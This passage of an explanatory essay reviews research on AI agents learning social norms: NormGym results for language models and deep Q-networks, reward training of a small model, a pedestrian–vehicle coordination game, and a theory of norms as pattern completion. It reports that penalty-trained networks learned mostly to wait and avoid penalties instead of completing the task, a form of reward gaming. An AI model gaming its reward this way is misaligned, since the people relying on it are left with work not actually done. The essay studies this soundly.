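For the language models, the reward is only a few lines of text in the prompt, and their weights don't change. Each model spends 200 steps in the café and writes its best guess about the norm at every step. It then uses its final guess in three new episodes in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

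| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

Four smaller models (Ministral-3-8B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Li and colleagues did not test any newer models, so the scores may already understate what language models can do.

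Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in new places as in the café, which is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a safe route. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when Li and colleagues gave it the norm, so its main weakness was working out norms, not following them. The agents with hand-set guilt had the opposite problem, because they had the rule from the start but might still break it if the penalty was too small.

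The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. These made up 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses and included bans on entering certain areas. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer made the same kind of mistake, although it reasoned with explicit probabilities.

The reported joint success rate for people was higher, at 88.0%, but this is the average of the best human result for each of 25 norms. Fifty people tried two norms each, so about four people tried each norm. If every attempt either succeeded or failed completely, and each person had a 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed about 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that an average person would beat Claude Opus 5.

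### Learning from other people's mistakes

After each step, Li and colleagues compared the model's guess with the true norm. The guesses improved most after the model itself violated the norm, less after someone else did, and hardly at all after the model saw others comply. By contrast, most people said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. It then observed other agents make 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but revised the rule only when it received an X itself. A learner that treated each move as independent evidence and lowered the odds of the rule by only 10% each time would have reduced them by a factor of about 80 million.

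Part of this weakness may come from how Li and colleagues set up the models' memory. The printed prompts keep the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which the newcomer itself received an X. They describe the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appear only as marks in the current image. A model could still mention those marks in its reasoning or its guess, which the memory keeps. But this setup made a model's own mistakes easier to notice and remember than other agents' mistakes. A fairer comparison would record everyone's sanctions in the same way.

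### A reward learner that has read nothing

In the same study, Li and colleagues directly tested whether agents can learn these norms from reward. They trained deep Q-networks, the neural-network version of Q-learning, on the formula above. They trained a new network for each norm for a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Some networks had simple layers and others had convolutional layers, which are better at processing maps and images.

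| Network | Penalties for violations and collisions | Goals reached in the café | Joint success in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Simple | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties made the networks much worse at their task and only slightly better at keeping the norm. With penalties, the networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited. Waiting for a whole 100-step episode loses 10 points, half as many as one violation. These networks had learned to avoid penalties, much like the inequity-averse agents that stopped eating. In new places, both types had a joint success rate of only 2.0%.

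Li and colleagues then added 6 points for each move towards the goal and subtracted 6 for each move away from it. This extra reward guided the networks towards the goal but gave them no information about the norm. The networks reached more of their goals (39.0% and 54.7%), but joint success was 8.7% for the simple network and 7.3% for the convolutional one.

These networks couldn't learn some of the norms because, as with the turn-taking reward, they lacked the necessary memory. One norm forbids moving on four turns in a row, but the network's input includes only its latest move. Missing memory can't explain every failure, though, because the networks also failed every test of the queueing norms, which depend largely on where the agents are standing.

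These results are a reason for caution about the claim that reinforcement learning can model norms. The reward favours keeping the norm, yet the learners rarely found a policy that both kept it and reached the goals. Designing a suitable reward is therefore only part of the problem. Still, deep Q-learning is a basic method, and Li and colleagues trained each type of network only once per norm, so a better learner might do well with the same reward.

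### Rewarding a model for understanding norms

Reward can also train a language model in the skill of working out norms. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, using 33 norms for training and 17 others for testing. They gave it records of what had happened in the café and rewarded it for one of four tasks:

- **Norm selection:** choosing the true norm from a list.
- **Compliant action:** choosing a good move that keeps the norm.
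- **Norm judgement:** saying whether another agent's move breaks the norm.
- **Action and judgement:** a mixture of the last two tasks.

The model answered each question four times. An answer's score was its reward minus the average reward of the other three, and training made answers with positive scores more likely. If only one answer was right, for example, it scored 1 and each wrong answer scored −0.33, leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting.

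| Training task | Accuracy on that task before training | Accuracy after training | Joint success in the full game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm selection | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Compliant action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Norm judgement | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Action and judgement | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

Training clearly improved the skills, even for norms the model hadn't trained on. Its accuracy at judging others rose from close to 50%, which guessing would give, to around 80%. But it gave its opinion only when asked, so this doesn't show that it would object to a violation unprompted.

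These skills barely helped in the full game, where the untrained model had no joint successes. Testing 17 norms with three episodes each gives only 51 episodes, so the best result, 13.7%, is 7 successes, and 3.9% is 2. With one training run per task and norm family, this is weak evidence that the mixture works better than the rest. The trained models still learned almost nothing from other agents' violations. Li and colleagues used a model with about 4 billion parameters, and the same training might do more for a larger one.

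### The same principles as a prompt and as a reward

Few studies give an agent the same norm in two forms. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses points by speeding up or slowing down, and gains 50 for crossing first. If they collide, the driver ends with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

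Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 games between people and identified three principles that distinguished the smooth ones. The outcome should become predictable early, one player should press ahead while the other gives way, and the player with the advantage, such as the one closer to the crossing, should usually go first.

Yang and colleagues put these three principles into the prompts of five language models. In short tests against recorded human players, the models balanced avoiding collisions and getting across first better than they did with a plain description of the game. The models were too slow to play live, so the team trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With people as partners, the network that copied decisions made under the three principles earned a joint score nearly four times that of the network based on the plain prompt,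 and 43% higher than that of two people playing together.

For the second form, they trained a network by reinforcement learning and added these terms to its reward at each step:

0.010 × ΔW/100 − 0.010 × max(E − 5.27, 0) − 0.020 × |S − 90|/90

ΔW is the change in the two players' expected total score. E measures how uncertain the outcome has been so far, and 5.27 is the level that separated smooth games from the others. S is the sum of the players' social value orientations in degrees. If both players race ahead with orientations of 30°, S is 60 and the last term subtracts about 0.007. The pedestrian loses 3 points at the end of the game if there is a collision, so the new terms act mainly as small early warnings.

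The network with these terms settled at an estimated collision probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for one that learned from the task reward alone. It also had the highest average individual score and the highest joint score in a tournament of ten computer players. The network that had copied the prompted model came close behind on individual score, so the principles were useful in both forms.

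The comparison provides less evidence about why the extra terms worked. Yang and colleagues also doubled the penalty for a likely collision in the version with those terms, which could explain some of the improvement in safety. The reward has no separate term for the third principle. S is 90 when one player is at 10° and the other at 80°, but also when both hesitate at 45°, so it doesn't show whether they have agreed on who goes first. Only the copies of the prompted model played against people, so we don't know how people would get on with the reward-trained network.

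These principles may also not be norms. They describe what happens when two people coordinate well, and nobody in the game expresses disapproval of a player who ignores them.

### Sanctions as information

All of these rewards represent a norm as a change in an action's value. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue that people can follow norms without any reward. Some of them had worked on the agents that learned from public sanctions, and they now class that work with the theories they oppose.

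On their theory, people act by completing patterns, as a language model completes a text. Someone in an unfamiliar café in effect asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They answer from memory and from the culture they have absorbed, then act on the answer. Weighing up options and choosing the best one is just another pattern, which people have learned to use when it seems appropriate.

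On this view, a sanction is information that changes which action seems the natural continuation. Suppose, using invented figures, that Charlie has a cough and there is a 60% chance he will go to the café. Alice then tells him that Becka behaved disgracefully by going there with symptoms. If his chance of going falls to 20%, Alice's remark has worked as a sanction, although she wasn't criticising Charlie and Becka never heard it.

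This is the theory's best argument against treating a sanction simply as reward. Charlie has neither gained nor lost anything, so the Q-learning formula has no new reward with which to update his estimate. Yet people learn norms from gossip and from seeing others get into trouble. The theory also explains why the same gesture can be an insult in one country and mean nothing in another, since people have to learn what counts as disapproval.

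Defenders of reward can respond by adding a learned model of the norm to the agent. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned from punishments that other agents received, and Oldenburg and Tan's agents learned from watching others comply. Both sets of agents learned the norm by observation, and a built-in reward or penalty gave them a reason to act on it. Learning from third parties therefore counts against learning from reward alone, but not against combining reward with a norm model.

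Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour and that reward-based theories can explain much of the same evidence. They prefer their own theory because it is simpler. A modeller who uses reward has to choose a number for every reward and penalty, and small changes in those numbers can reverse the result, as they did for Becka's guilt. But a network that has learned a whole culture isn't obviously simpler than a formula with two weights. The theory also starts with adults who already know their culture, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that it explains less about how a culture began or how children acquire it.

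*NormGym* also fits the theory poorly. If language models are a good guide to how people learn norms, they should learn a lot from precedent and from other people's sanctions, but the models learned mostly from their own. The uneven memory in that experiment may explain this, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but the experiment is worth repeating with better records.

To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment has to separate knowing a norm from having a reason to keep it. In *NormGym*, researchers could tell a model the norm and then change only the penalty in the prompt, from 20 points to 1 and then to 0. An agent that weighs rewards should start taking the forbidden shortcut once the penalty is smaller than what the shortcut saves, whereas one that completes patterns might keep the norm even at 0, because the prompt still describes a group that expects it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.7%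 is consistent with both accounts, since its instructions included both the norm and a penalty of 20 points.

The reverse test would keep the payoffs and the norm the same and change only the description of the agent, for example from "a regular customer" to "a health inspector". If the model's confidence that the norm applied to it stayed the same but its behavior changed, a fixed penalty couldn't explain the change. A reward account could add a separate penalty for every role, but it would then need many more parameters, which would strengthen the argument from simplicity. People would be harder to test this way, because they may have an internal penalty that no experimenter can set to 0.
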